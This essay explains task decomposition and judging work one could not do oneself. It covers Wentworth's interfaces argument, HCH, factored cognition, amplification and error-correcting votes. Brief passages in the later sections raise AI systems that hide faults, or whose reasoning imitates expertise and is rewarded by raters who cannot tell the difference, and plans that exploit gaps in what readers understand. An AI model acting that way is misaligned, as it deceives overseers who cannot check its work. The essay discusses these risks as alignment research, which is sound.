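# Splitting Tasks and Judging Answers Without Knowing the Field

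## What it means to split a task and judge an answer one could not produce

Task decomposition is the division of a task into parts that different workers do and someone then puts back together. Verification is establishing that a given answer is right, as opposed to producing one. People rely on both whenever they hand over work they could not do themselves, as when a town council commissions a bridge or a company asks a set of AI programs to write its software. Economists, students of organisations and computer scientists have all written about these problems. They matter particularly to researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend on splitting hard questions into easy ones or on having a person judge work that the person could not have done.

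Economists speak of a principal who engages an agent. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call the two parties a delegator and a delegatee in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and AI programs should hand work to one another. They add that delegation transfers responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task. In plainer terms, the delegator wants something done and hands over all or part of it, a worker (human or machine) does a part, and the judge decides whether the result is good enough. The delegator and judge are often the same person, and that person often knows less about the work than anyone else involved.

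### A booking system in three parts

Suppose the owner of a small music school in Lisbon, who sells lessons by video and cannot program, wants her pupils to book online. She hires three contractors. One builds the web page where pupils pick a lesson, another builds the calendar that stores the bookings, and the third builds the rota that shows each teacher when to log in. She gives each contractor a page of written requirements. All three deliver in January. The owner tries every part, then books herself a lesson from the office. It appears on the rota at the right hour, so she pays the invoices.

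The page shows lesson times in the pupil's local time and passes on the time the pupil clicks without converting it. The calendar contractor assumed every incoming time was Lisbon time and converted it to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference clock, for storage, which is sound practice. The rota contractor assumed the stored times were Lisbon time and printed them unchanged. Lisbon is on UTC in winter and an hour ahead of it in summer, and Berlin is an hour ahead of Lisbon all year. A lesson at 10:00 Lisbon time is therefore handled as follows.

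| Pupil's city | Month | Time the pupil clicks | Time in the calendar | Time on the teacher's rota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | January | 10:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 (right) |
| Berlin | January | 11:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 (an hour late) |
| Lisbon | July | 10:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 (an hour early) |
| Berlin | July | 11:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 (right, because two mistakes cancel) |

The owner's own trial was the top row.

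Her written requirements were a specification, a statement of what the result must satisfy. Some goods are easy to specify completely. In his essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of gasoline. A buyer names a quantity, a type, a time and a place, and existing standards settle any remaining ambiguity. He puts intellectual work at the other extreme, because a non-expert buyer often cannot tell a good job from a sloppy one, let alone write down the difference in advance. Under the music school's requirements, the rota had to show "the time of the lesson", and no standard settled whose clock that meant.

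The requirements left out context, the background knowledge, earlier decisions and purposes that affect a piece of work without appearing in it. The owner knew that some of her pupils lived in Germany and the contractors knew that programs handle clock times differently, but nobody knew both, or nobody connected them. Tomašev and colleagues treat the amount of context a task requires as one of its basic properties, and they describe two ways in which a gap in standing or experience keeps people from sharing it. The more experienced party assumes that the other knows more than he does and gives too little detail, or the less experienced one has doubts about a request and keeps quiet. Either could have happened in Lisbon, where the owner had the authority and the contractors had the expertise.

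An interface, in the narrow sense, is what the builder of one part must know about another. Here it would have been a single sentence saying that every time passed between the parts is in UTC. Wentworth uses the word more broadly, for any method or tool that translates between two structures, such as what a person wants and how a machine works. He includes people, so a tax accountant is an interface to the tax code. Wentworth once listened to a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one element to the top of a web page. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, so the same instruction meant two different things. They at least knew they were misunderstanding each other, whereas the three contractors didn't argue because "the time of the lesson" seemed perfectly clear to each of them.

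### Finding the cut and judging the result

The owner had to find a way to split the job into pieces that people could work on separately, and she had to decide whether the work they returned was any good.

She split the task by the divisions she could see, which were what pupils look at, what the office keeps and what teachers read. A professional might well have chosen the same three pieces, but would have added the sentence about UTC. Writing it would have taken no effort, but only someone who already expected trouble with clocks would have thought to.

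The owner misjudged the work at the same point where she had divided it badly. Each contractor could honestly vouch for his own part, and even a close inspection of each part on its own would have found no defect. The fault was in how the parts connected. Only someone who understands both sides of a split can see that it is a bad one, which here meant knowing what the page sends and what the calendar requires. The owner knew neither, so she couldn't see her mistake in dividing the work. She could have hired a fourth contractor to check the whole, and a good one would have found the fault, but she would have had to tell a good contractor from a bad one.

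Complaints from Berlin would have reached her within a week or so, and a music school survives such a mistake, but a spacecraft may not. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, and *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* reported NASA's preliminary finding that one team had used English units (inches, feet and pounds) and the other metric units for a key operation. According to a later NASA safety bulletin (2009), the project did have a written specification of the interface, but neither the programmers nor the testers of the software in question used it properly, and the investigation board found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test of the software. Several anomalies during the flight hinted at the error. The operations team missed their meaning, partly because its members communicated badly and partly because they did not fully understand the spacecraft's design.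 So writing down the sentence that the music school lacked is not always enough. Someone also has to read it, and someone has to know enough to connect odd results with it.

### Long multiplication

Some work has neither difficulty. To multiply 4,738 by 296, one can use the fact that 296 is 200 + 90 + 6:

4,738 × 296 = (4,738 × 200) + (4,738 × 90) + (4,738 × 6)

Three people in separate rooms can each calculate one product and return 947,600, 426,420 and 28,428. A fourth, who can only add, combines them to get 1,402,448. None of them needs to know what the numbers count or why anyone wants the answer. No one has to work out how to split the task either, because the same rule splits every multiplication.

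Even this job has an interface, which is the convention about who supplies the zeros. Suppose that the person with the 90 multiplies by 9, returns 42,642 and leaves the adder to supply the missing zero, while the adder assumes it is already there. Both do their own sums correctly, but the total comes out at 1,018,670. Casting out nines, a traditional check that compares remainders after division by nine, would miss this error. 4,738 leaves 4 and 296 leaves 8, and their product is 32, which leaves 5, so the answer must also leave 5. Both the right total and the wrong one do, because a misplaced zero never changes the remainder. Dividing the total by 296 exposes the error, and anyone who can divide can do it without knowing how the others worked. The school method is safe because it states its convention about zeros in full and because a complete check by rule exists.

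Checking an answer by rule can still be slow. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. A finished sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, while a claim such as "eat only bison and broccoli" takes seconds to make and years to test. Wei is measuring effort, whereas the judge in Lisbon lacked knowledge. Checking a 900-digit sum is tedious but needs no expertise. A programmer could have spotted the clock problem in a few minutes, but the owner did not know how to look for it.

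Wei says that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether the site works. That seems right for faults that appear on the tester's screen. The owner was such a layperson, and in January her site worked. Wei also observes that earlier research can make checking much easier, as when a programmer prepares test cases with ample coverage and then runs any proposed solution against them. The table above is a small set of such test cases. With it, the owner could have found the fault in an afternoon without understanding the code, but someone who understood clocks had to write the table first.

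### The answer, the worker and the question

The owner judged the work itself by paying the invoices. Judging an answer is hard even when the judge can see all of it. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to delegate thinking, gives an everyday example in *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. A person deciding between glasses and laser eye surgery hears from one expert that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and from another that over ten years the operation will save more money and time than it takes. The person cannot easily check the outcome, which may take years to appear and be hard to interpret. The person also cannot follow the experts' full reasoning, having consulted them because they know more.

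Many people in that position judge the worker instead, by asking about qualifications, past jobs and what other clients thought. This is reasonable, but it would not have helped in Lisbon, where all three contractors were competent and honest. Judging a worker also takes some knowledge, because a client who cannot recognise good work may be no better at recognising the people who do it. Ordinary commerce still works, and Wentworth suggests some reasons in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as johnswentworth. Often the person who outsources a job could have done it, such as a manager who used to be an engineer. Often the purchase is a very standardised product. Sometimes the real aim is only to keep up appearances before people who are not experts either. The hard cases are those where none of these reasons applies.

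The owner might also have asked whether she had commissioned the right thing. She wanted pupils and teachers to turn up at the same time, but she asked for a page, a calendar and a rota that each worked, and the contractors could deliver all three without achieving that. Perhaps she should have asked whether to build anything, since she could have rented a booking service that thousands of other schools had already tried, an option the contractors had little reason to mention.

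Ought makes a related distinction between closed tasks, where anyone can see whether the worker has succeeded, and open-ended ones, where a large part of the job is working out what would count as success. Persuading Bob to buy a book is closed, because either he buys it or he does not. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because someone first has to discover what he needs help with and what kind of help he would value. A delegator who assigns the first task in place of the second can easily verify the result, but Bob may end up with a book that does not help him.

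### Where the question comes from

Wentworth connected the two difficulties in a comment on his 2021 post "The Plan", a question-and-answer account of his research priorities. In the post, he briefly dismissed HCH, an imagined tree of people who answer questions by consulting copies of themselves, as an infinite bureaucracy that would fail for the same reasons real ones do. A reader objected that real bureaucracies fail because bosses give orders that subordinates have to carry out, whereas a person at the top of such a tree would evaluate the answers that came back.

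Wentworth answered that this was wrong about bureaucracies. In the ones he had known, junior staff made judgement calls all the time, since no instruction covers every case, a great deal of information flowed upwards, and most people meant well. He thought large organisations fail because interfaces are scarce, meaning that people find it hard to discover new ways to divide a problem neatly. One major reason for the scarcity, he said, is that it is hard to tell who has done a good job in a field without background knowledge of it. He said he formed this picture while working in and around organisations that were trying to grow. His account is perceptive, but it is based on that experience and not on a systematic comparison of organisations.

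There are four broad views on the question. Wentworth thinks that clean divisions are rare and that judges need knowledge of their own, so some of the thinking in a hard job cannot be delegated. Researchers who work on factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* connects with Paul Christiano's alignment proposals, hope to answer hard questions by combining many small pieces of thinking, each done by a worker who sees almost nothing of the whole. Proponents of debate would have two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and expect each to show a less knowledgeable judge where the other goes wrong. Those who rely on tests and outcomes hold that a judge does not need to understand the work if there is a reliable way to check the result. Tomašev and colleagues therefore advise delegators to keep dividing a task until the available checks can verify every piece.

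## The view that clean divisions are rare and judges need their own knowledge

Wentworth has made his case in essays, forum posts and long exchanges with critics. Put together, it comes to roughly this:

1. What people want rarely has the same structure as the system that could provide it, and specialists in different fields see the same work differently. Someone or something has to translate.
2. Where the system is complex, good translations are scarce. So are good ways of dividing a new problem into parts that people can work on separately.
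3. A plan that relies on dividing every hard question needs a good division at every level. A single piece that nobody can divide without losing something important can sink the whole plan.
4. Telling good work from bad in a field takes some knowledge of the field. So does telling who else has that knowledge.
5. A delegator who lacks the knowledge often cannot see that the work has gone wrong, and so cannot put it right by trying again.

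Therefore the delegator must still do some of the thinking in a hard job, and their own understanding limits what anyone else, however capable, can do for them.

The claims about dividing tasks and the claims about judging answers are independent. Someone who could split every problem perfectly would still have to judge the answers. The conclusion depends mostly on the claims about judging, while the claims about dividing count against factored cognition in particular.

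### Why translation is scarce

*Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* opens with a refrigerator once owned by Don Norman, who writes about the design of everyday things. It had one control for the freezer and one for the fresh food, and Norman could not get the temperatures right. But the refrigerator had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat, and the other set how the cold air was split between the two compartments.

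Some invented numbers show why this is frustrating. Suppose the machine makes 10 units of cold and sends 6 to the freezer and 4 to the fresh food. The owner wants to keep the freezer at 6 but raise the fresh food to 5. If she changes only the share, to half and half, the freezer drops to 5. If she changes only the total, she has to raise it to 12.5, and the freezer goes up to 7.5. She has to turn both controls, raising the total to 11 and cutting the freezer's share from 60% to about 55%, which she wouldn't think to do if she believed the labels.

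A better label might solve Norman's problem, because the machine is simple once someone explains it. Wentworth thinks the same is true of doors and most websites, but not of contract law, where even a summary of the important parts would fill a book. People who need a contract therefore pay a lawyer to put their wishes into legal terms. Tax accountants and lobbyists do similar work, as do programmers, who translate what people want into code. Wentworth infers from how large and expensive these industries are that translation into complex systems is very scarce.

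That is a fair inference, although some of what lawyers charge reflects licensing rules that keep competitors out. The same industries also show that people who cannot read a tax code can still buy help with their tax returns, even if that help is scarce.

Wentworth contrasts gasoline with expert work to explain when something can be bought on good terms. Because gasoline is easy to specify, many sellers compete on price. Buyers of expert work cannot rely on a specification, so they need other ways to make sure the job is done well. Sometimes these fail and no sale takes place, as when the owner of a sound used car cannot easily prove that it is sound. Wentworth sees the same difficulty in smart contracts, programs that pay out money automatically when a condition is met. A programmer can offer a reward for anything that code can recognise, but code cannot recognise most of what people want.

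Specialists need translators among themselves too. The designer and the engineer who argued over "put this at the top" wanted the same web page, and neither had any reason to mislead the other. Wentworth's explanation is that people describe the parts of a job that matter in their own field and listen for those parts when others speak. Often they do not know what a colleague in another field needs to hear. (Others, among them the computer engineer Wei Dai, put more of the blame for failures in organisations on conflicting interests.)

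People who have worked on both sides are valuable for this reason. Wentworth's example is the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required American officers to serve alongside other branches of the military before promotion to general or admiral (he mistakenly says lieutenant). By his account, the top commanders opposed the bill as meddling but praised it after the first Iraq war. Their change of opinion suggests that the military had too few such people, although the Act was only one of many changes in those years. The Act also shows that an organisation can choose to produce more of them.

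### One piece that will not divide

Wentworth agrees that people divide a great deal of work successfully. Production lines are his standard example, and he thinks that any competitive market in interchangeable goods rests on a good division of some production problem. He is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. He also accepts that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person, but he doubts that they can do so when each handles only a small, simple task and nobody does a large part of the thinking.

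A plan to solve AI alignment by division would require someone to divide the problem, then its parts, and then their parts, without missing anything crucial. Finding many problems that divide well does not show that the plan will work, because one problem that divides badly is enough to stop it.

A large plan is safe only if each division is very reliable. Suppose a plan contains 200 pieces that need dividing, each has a 99% chance of dividing cleanly, and the chances are independent. The chance that all 200 divide cleanly is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If each piece has a 99.9% chance, it is about 82%. The 99% and 99.9% figures are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

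The plan might still work if each piece that divides badly gets a second, independent attempt. The chance of success at the original 99% then rises from 13% to about 98%. But someone has to notice that the first attempt was bad, and the music school's owner could not. So the argument about indivisible pieces is much stronger when the argument about judging is also true. If someone can reliably spot a bad division, a few pieces that are hard to divide do little more than delay the work.

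A piece of work that cannot be divided is also less serious for ordinary organisations than for factored cognition. A company that cannot split a design problem can give all of it to one good engineer for six months. HCH cannot do this, because everyone in the tree has only a short time to think.

Dividing a problem can help even when the solution can't be assembled from separate parts. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Before inventing it, Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues listed smaller properties that they wanted, built systems that had one or two of them, and gradually combined more. The final method does not have a separate part for each property. Dividing the problem helped them find the method, but giving each property to a different worker and joining the results would not have worked.

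### Who judges the judge

A client who hires an adviser to judge the work still has to choose the adviser. If the client doesn't know enough to tell real expertise from a prestigious imitation, they very likely don't know enough to tell which advisers can. Hiring someone to choose the adviser raises the same problem, and Wentworth concludes that no amount of delegation avoids it.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth's post applying his argument to AI, quotes a long passage by the investor and programmer Paul Graham, who calls a version of this the design paradox. Graham says a company cannot make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste will not recognise one. Portfolios do not help people who cannot judge them, and he thinks prizes and past jobs depend mostly on fashion and connections.

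Wentworth's historical case is smallpox, which killed Louis XV of France in May 1774 despite his government's wealth and some of the most respected doctors in Europe. That same year, an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, scratched matter from a cow with cowpox into the arms of his wife and children. Dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox did not catch smallpox, and Jesty's family never caught smallpox. If the king had offered a fortune for a way to protect himself, Jesty might have come forward, but so would many people selling useless cures, and the king could not have told them apart. This is persuasive about 1774, but someone who knew how to run a medical trial could have picked Jesty out without knowing anything about infection. The king lacked a method for comparing treatments, which is separate from medical knowledge and applies across diseases.

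The regress is therefore a problem only if choosing a judge takes about as much knowledge as judging the work, and often it takes less. A patient who could not assess an operation may still find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived, though that can mislead someone who does not know that the best surgeons get the sickest patients. Wentworth's wording allows for this, since he says only that the ignorance "very likely" repeats itself.

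If a worker partway down a chain misreads a question, whoever asked it may notice and explain again, but only the delegator can catch a misreading of the original question. Wentworth made this point about HCH. A reader replied that the delegator need not divide the question and could instead pass it on word for word to many teams, who would try different approaches and criticise one another's work. Anyone lower down who was unsure of the meaning could look back at the original and ask.

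Wentworth answered that writing a question in English already loses part of it. He said that even when a boss at a software company explains a whole problem in reasonable detail, without splitting it, the staff quite often solve the wrong one. The reader's remedy should help whenever a worker notices that something is unclear, but it would not have helped the music school, where no contractor noticed anything to ask about.

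The reader also suggested, in effect, that a capable team could use the tree to find out what the team had overlooked. Wentworth doubted it. If the tree misses an important question and the people at the top don't know the question themselves, they will see no sign that it is missing.

### The Client

The 2023 post's main image is a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that this is impossible (on a flat sheet, no more than two lines can be mutually perpendicular). The client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth uses "The Client" to mean anyone who delegates intellectual work they could not do themselves.

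With luck, a well-meaning expert ignores the nonsense and does what the client needs. But the expert may instead deliver something that looks right and hide its faults, which could be profitable. The two may also wrongly believe that they understand each other, or the expert may guess wrong about what the client wants. Wentworth adds that the sketch is too optimistic because it starts with a competent and honest expert. In reality, such a client is at least as likely to have hired someone equally clueless, or someone willing to hide problems.

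People who want AI systems to do alignment research face the same choice, except that they choose which behaviour to encourage instead of whom to hire. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Raters who cannot tell expert reasoning about alignment from a good imitation will reward both.

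Most trades improve by trial and error, which works only when somebody notices the error. In all of Wentworth's examples, the client fails without knowing it and so cannot learn from the failure. He grants that clients sometimes notice, but thinks the ignorance that causes a failure also tends to keep them from seeing it.

Wentworth illustrates this with a language model that only continues text. The model proposes a plan, someone asks it whether people will be happy with the results, and it answers yes. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. The boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that a prediction about text is very weak evidence of whether the plan is any good. The example fits the text predictors of a few years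 ago better than the chat systems that companies now train to answer questions, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. But people commonly make the underlying mistake of ruling out one kind of failure and assuming there is no other.

In a reply to Wentworth, the commenter Dalcy suggested training a model only on text from before a known discovery, such as Claude Shannon's information theory, and seeing whether it arrives at something equivalent. This would give a client who doesn't know the field something to learn from, and the client would need to know only the established answer. Dalcy conceded that there are probably too few good historical cases, and that a model that rediscovers old ideas might not do as well on new ones.

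### Better controls or a better client

Many mistakes that look like the user's fault come from poor design. Wentworth retells an old story about a bomber in which the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident. The fix was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. AI designers could do something similar, for instance by making the display feel less like a conversation, so that people are less likely to treat the system's output as an expert's sincere opinion.

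Wentworth expects real gains from this but sees two limits. Some ideas make sense only to people who have already learned several others, and no display can shorten that learning much. The more serious limit is that designers have to know which mistakes to prevent. Whoever thought of the rubber wheel knew that pilots were confusing two levers. A designer who does not know how people misread an AI system's answers about alignment cannot design against it. A client looking for a designer who does know still has to judge experts.

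Wentworth therefore advises delegators to learn the field themselves. They need not master it, because he thinks partial knowledge "degrades well", meaning that a client who knows somewhat more will usually catch somewhat more errors. The boss who trusted the text predictor might have hesitated after reading about failures other than deception. Wentworth says that people who hope to hand over the alignment of systems much smarter than themselves should study the hard parts of that problem, not the tricks used to align current models, since otherwise they won't know what to ask when it matters. He admits that nobody is likely to become a proper expert in time.

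### People delegate expert work every day

In a reply to Wentworth, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument proves far too much, because people hand over thinking all the time and most office jobs consist of it. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, nor could the head of Boeing design an airliner, yet both products work. Paulson's explanation is that being confident that work is right is very often easier than doing it. That is a general claim and needs its own evidence.

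Wentworth replied that he was describing what happens by default, not in every case, and that he expected disappointing results more often than disasters. He added that a leader doesn't need to be able to do all the work, as long as they could do any single piece of it that isn't a standard product. He guessed that Steve Jobs basically could and that Cook can't, and thought this was a major reason Apple has had no comparable success since Jobs. Boeing has nobody like Jobs, so he expected its aircraft to be "wildly suboptimal".

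This part of his defence is weak. Nobody knows what the best possible airliner would look like, so it is hard to say how far Boeing falls short of it. He also began by claiming that some work cannot be handed over, but now claims only that it comes back less good than it might have been, a result most delegators would settle for.

He was more convincing about why ordinary delegation succeeds. He pointed out that placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have some idea of what should work and can often tell when a colleague is doing poor work. The client benefits from a judgement that other people have already made. If that is right, a delegator needs little knowledge in a settled profession with recognised standards, and much more in a new field whose experts do not yet agree on what good work looks like. Alignment is closer to the second case. The argument would then apply to fewer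 cases than the sketch about red lines suggests, but it would still cover the delegation Wentworth cares most about.

Simon Fischer asked whether software was an obvious counterexample, since a client can click around a program and see whether it works. Wentworth answered that his uncle, who is in the septic business, paid someone to build an app to track customers, and the app is a mess. Fischer replied that nobody needs to write code to notice that a program is slow and buggy, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. The uncle's trouble was that he could not recognise a competent developer beforehand and could not afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one. A richer uncle could have kept trying, because he could see when an app was bad. The case therefore supports the claim that experts are hard to choose, but counts against the claim that failure stays hidden.

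By the end of that exchange, Wentworth was confident that the phenomenon in the sketch is real and common, and that handing alignment research to AI would be a central example of it. He was less sure that he had explained it correctly.

### Understanding an idea and inventing it

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, thought the post had neglected its opponents' main hope. In her review, she argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client can benefit from expert work they could not have produced. If this were mostly false, she said, open debate would hardly work, and even someone who had solved alignment would fail to convince anyone. She also imagined an AI system trained to explain its answers as usefully as possible to its readers, which would reduce the misunderstandings that Wentworth describes.

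Kosoy raised doubts about her own suggestion. People who cannot judge alignment research cannot easily check whether a model that explains other subjects well also explains alignment well. A reckless company might simply ask its AI system for a plan and follow it. She thought outsourcing could still help somewhat if people moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, but she said nobody yet knew how to build those safeguards.

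Understanding an idea is usually easier than inventing it, and schools depend on this. But people can follow an explanation without noticing what it omits. A student can follow every line of a proof and miss the unstated assumption that makes it fail. Another commenter, aysja, made a similar point about AI, arguing that a plan with many steps may have consequences nobody thought to check, and that the more capable the system that wrote it, the harder it is to rule out that the system has exploited what its readers do not understand.

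The physicist and alignment researcher Steven Byrnes found the argument odd as a reason for people to do the research themselves, since anyone too ignorant to recognise a good solution will not find one alone either. Wentworth answered that people who want to hand over the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, and so have made little effort to understand it. That may be true of many of them, but it does not apply to someone who studies the problem first and delegates afterwards.

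Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said this was his own plan. He wanted people to work directly on alignment now, partly to prepare them to automate the research later, and said that non-experts work productively with experts all the time. Wentworth called him a good role model and hoped more people would follow his example. They still disagreed about how much a delegator has to know. Karnofsky thought that if today's alignment researchers could succeed given much more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with help from many AI systems of roughly human ability. Wentworth doubted that anyone yet understood the hard parts well enough to ask such systems the right questions.

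## The view that many workers with little context can answer hard questions

Wentworth thinks that a delegator's own understanding limits what anyone else can do for them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the staff of Ought start instead by asking how much a person could do with an enormous amount of help. In their thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question. That is enough time for many questions, but not for one about a field of physics the person has never heard of. They then suppose that the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves during those 15 minutes. The copies are just as able and willing and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Each copy also gets 100 copies of its own.

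Each person in the tree thinks for at most 15 minutes. One person with 100 copies has about 25 hours of thinking to draw on. A second level brings the total to 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work, and a third brings it to over a million people and about 250,000 hours. The factored cognition hypothesis is the claim that enough of these short pieces of thinking can together do what long thinking does.

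### One question, two levels down and back

Christiano described HCH in 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on:

HCH(question) = the person's answer, when the person may put other questions to HCH

A version that stops somewhere is easier to follow:

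HCH₀(question) = the person's answer alone

HCHₙ₊₁(question) = the person's answer with help from HCHₙ

The endless version fails if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because then no one in the tower of Hughs does any work. Questions can also go in a circle, in which case several sets of answers can fit the definition. Christiano accepts that some of these could be bad and that somebody would have to rule them out. The tree works only if people answer the easy questions themselves and pass on questions simpler than the one they received.

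*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Here is a small version with invented figures.

| Worker | Question the worker sees | What comes back from below | Answer the worker returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Should the city build tram line North or South? | Answers of A and B | South |
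| A | What would each line cost over 30 years? | Answers of A1 and A2 | North €550m, South €600m |
| A1 | What would each line cost to build? | Nothing | North €400m, South €300m |
| A2 | What would each line cost to maintain each year? | Nothing | North €5m, South €10m |
| B | How many trips a day would each line carry? | Answers of B1 and B2 | North 40,000, South 50,000 |
| B1 | How many people live or work near each line? | Nothing | North 200,000, South 250,000 |
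| B2 | How many daily tram trips do people near such lines make? | Nothing | One for every five people |

Worker A2 doesn't know that anyone is counting trips, and the person at the top never sees how A1 worked out the building costs. South costs €50m more and carries 10,000 more trips a day, or about 46 cents per extra trip over 30 years. The person at the top makes the value judgement about whether that is a good price.

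To answer properly, A1 needs the engineering plans, which may run to hundreds of pages, too many to read in 15 minutes. So the question includes a pointer, a reference to the plans that a worker can pass along unopened or open at the one page that matters. Workers can also return pointers in their answers, so an answer can be longer than its recipient could read. In a stronger version of HCH, a pointer can refer to another worker who remembers an earlier exchange. Christiano and colleagues hope that questions about a large document will break into questions about smaller and smaller parts of it, until each depends only on isolated facts.

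Workers with little context could plausibly check the length of a track. A contradiction between two distant pages is harder to find, since a 200-page plan has 19,900 pairs of pages, but a tree of a million workers could check every pair. Pointers help less when a worker can judge the plan only by keeping all of it in mind at once.

### Training a model on the answers

No one can hire a million copies of a person, so Christiano proposed training a model to stand in for them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and describes training as repeatedly teaching M to imitate Amp(M).

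The model starts by answering at random, so the human gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. The human can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, have the model answer them, and combine its answers. The model learns to copy the combined answers as well. The human never handles more than a few subquestions at a time, but each round lets the model imitate a deeper tree of subquestions. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how the human splits questions and combines answers, so they need the human less often.

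They tried this on five puzzles, with a short program in place of the human. In one, the model receives a table showing where a shuffle moves each of 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into where the first 20 take the item and where the next 20 take it from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how the program splits questions, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers point out that these puzzles can be split by following a rule, and that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

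Proponents like this approach mainly because it lets people supervise the steps of the work instead of only its results. A city that trained a model on how transit systems turn out would have to wait about ten years for each result. If it trained the model on what people like instead, it might get plans that merely look good. Ought later described the contrast as supervising process versus supervising outcomes. In a tree, every step is small enough for a person to understand and endorse, so a bad answer can only come from a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Proponents think this is a better starting point, but they do not claim that it guarantees good behaviour.

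Iterated amplification weakens that benefit, however, because the finished model is trained to produce the answers without the tree of subtasks behind them. Christiano and colleagues say that the model may solve a task in a totally different way from the human. They consider this an advantage, because it is often much more efficient to consider a problem whole. But then people have endorsed only the steps that produced the training answers, not the way the model reaches its own answers. Ought's 2022 tutorial on factored cognition uses "recipes", programs that spell out how to break a task down, so a person can inspect the steps.

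### A hundred steps at 99%

If an answer takes 100 steps and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Voting helps a great deal. If three workers do each step independently and the majority wins, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them make the same mistake. In the worst case, where only one wrong answer is possible, that happens about 3 times in 10,000. All 100 steps are then right about 97% of the time, for three times the work. Christiano noticed early on that voting works only if workers give matching answers. If a question has 99 different good answers and one bad one, three competent workers may well give three different good answers. He thought the workers would have to discuss their proposals and settle on one before voting could help.

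Where good answers do match, voting can prevent errors even in very long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced a single move, given only the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead, discarding replies that were too long or badly formatted. It finished without an error, even though individual calls to the relatively small model got about one move in a thousand wrong.

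In their formula, workers who are each right with probability p vote between the right answer and one wrong answer until one of them leads by k votes. The right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1−p)ᵏ). If workers are right 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 34% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and requiring a four-vote lead gives about a 99% chance. Increasing the required lead by one vote therefore makes up for much less reliable workers, as long as their errors are independent.

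Workers may tend to make the same mistake on a step, and voting then makes the answer less reliable. If 99 of the 100 steps are perfectly safe but nine workers out of ten get the last one wrong, the whole answer is right 10% of the time with one worker on each step. With three votes on each step, it is right only 2.8% of the time, because the majority is usually wrong on the last step. Even in the Hanoi experiment, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Discarding the long and badly formatted replies did little for the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases in which the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

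*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken voting. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N attempts are equivalent to N / (1 + (N−1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than about 3.3. The paper reports that giving each voter a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not work as a remedy.

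Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. HCH is an extreme case, because all its workers are the same person.

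Christiano treats misleading arguments as a separate problem from random error, because an argument clever enough to mislead him would also mislead ten copies of him. He hopes to deal with this problem by breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain such an argument.

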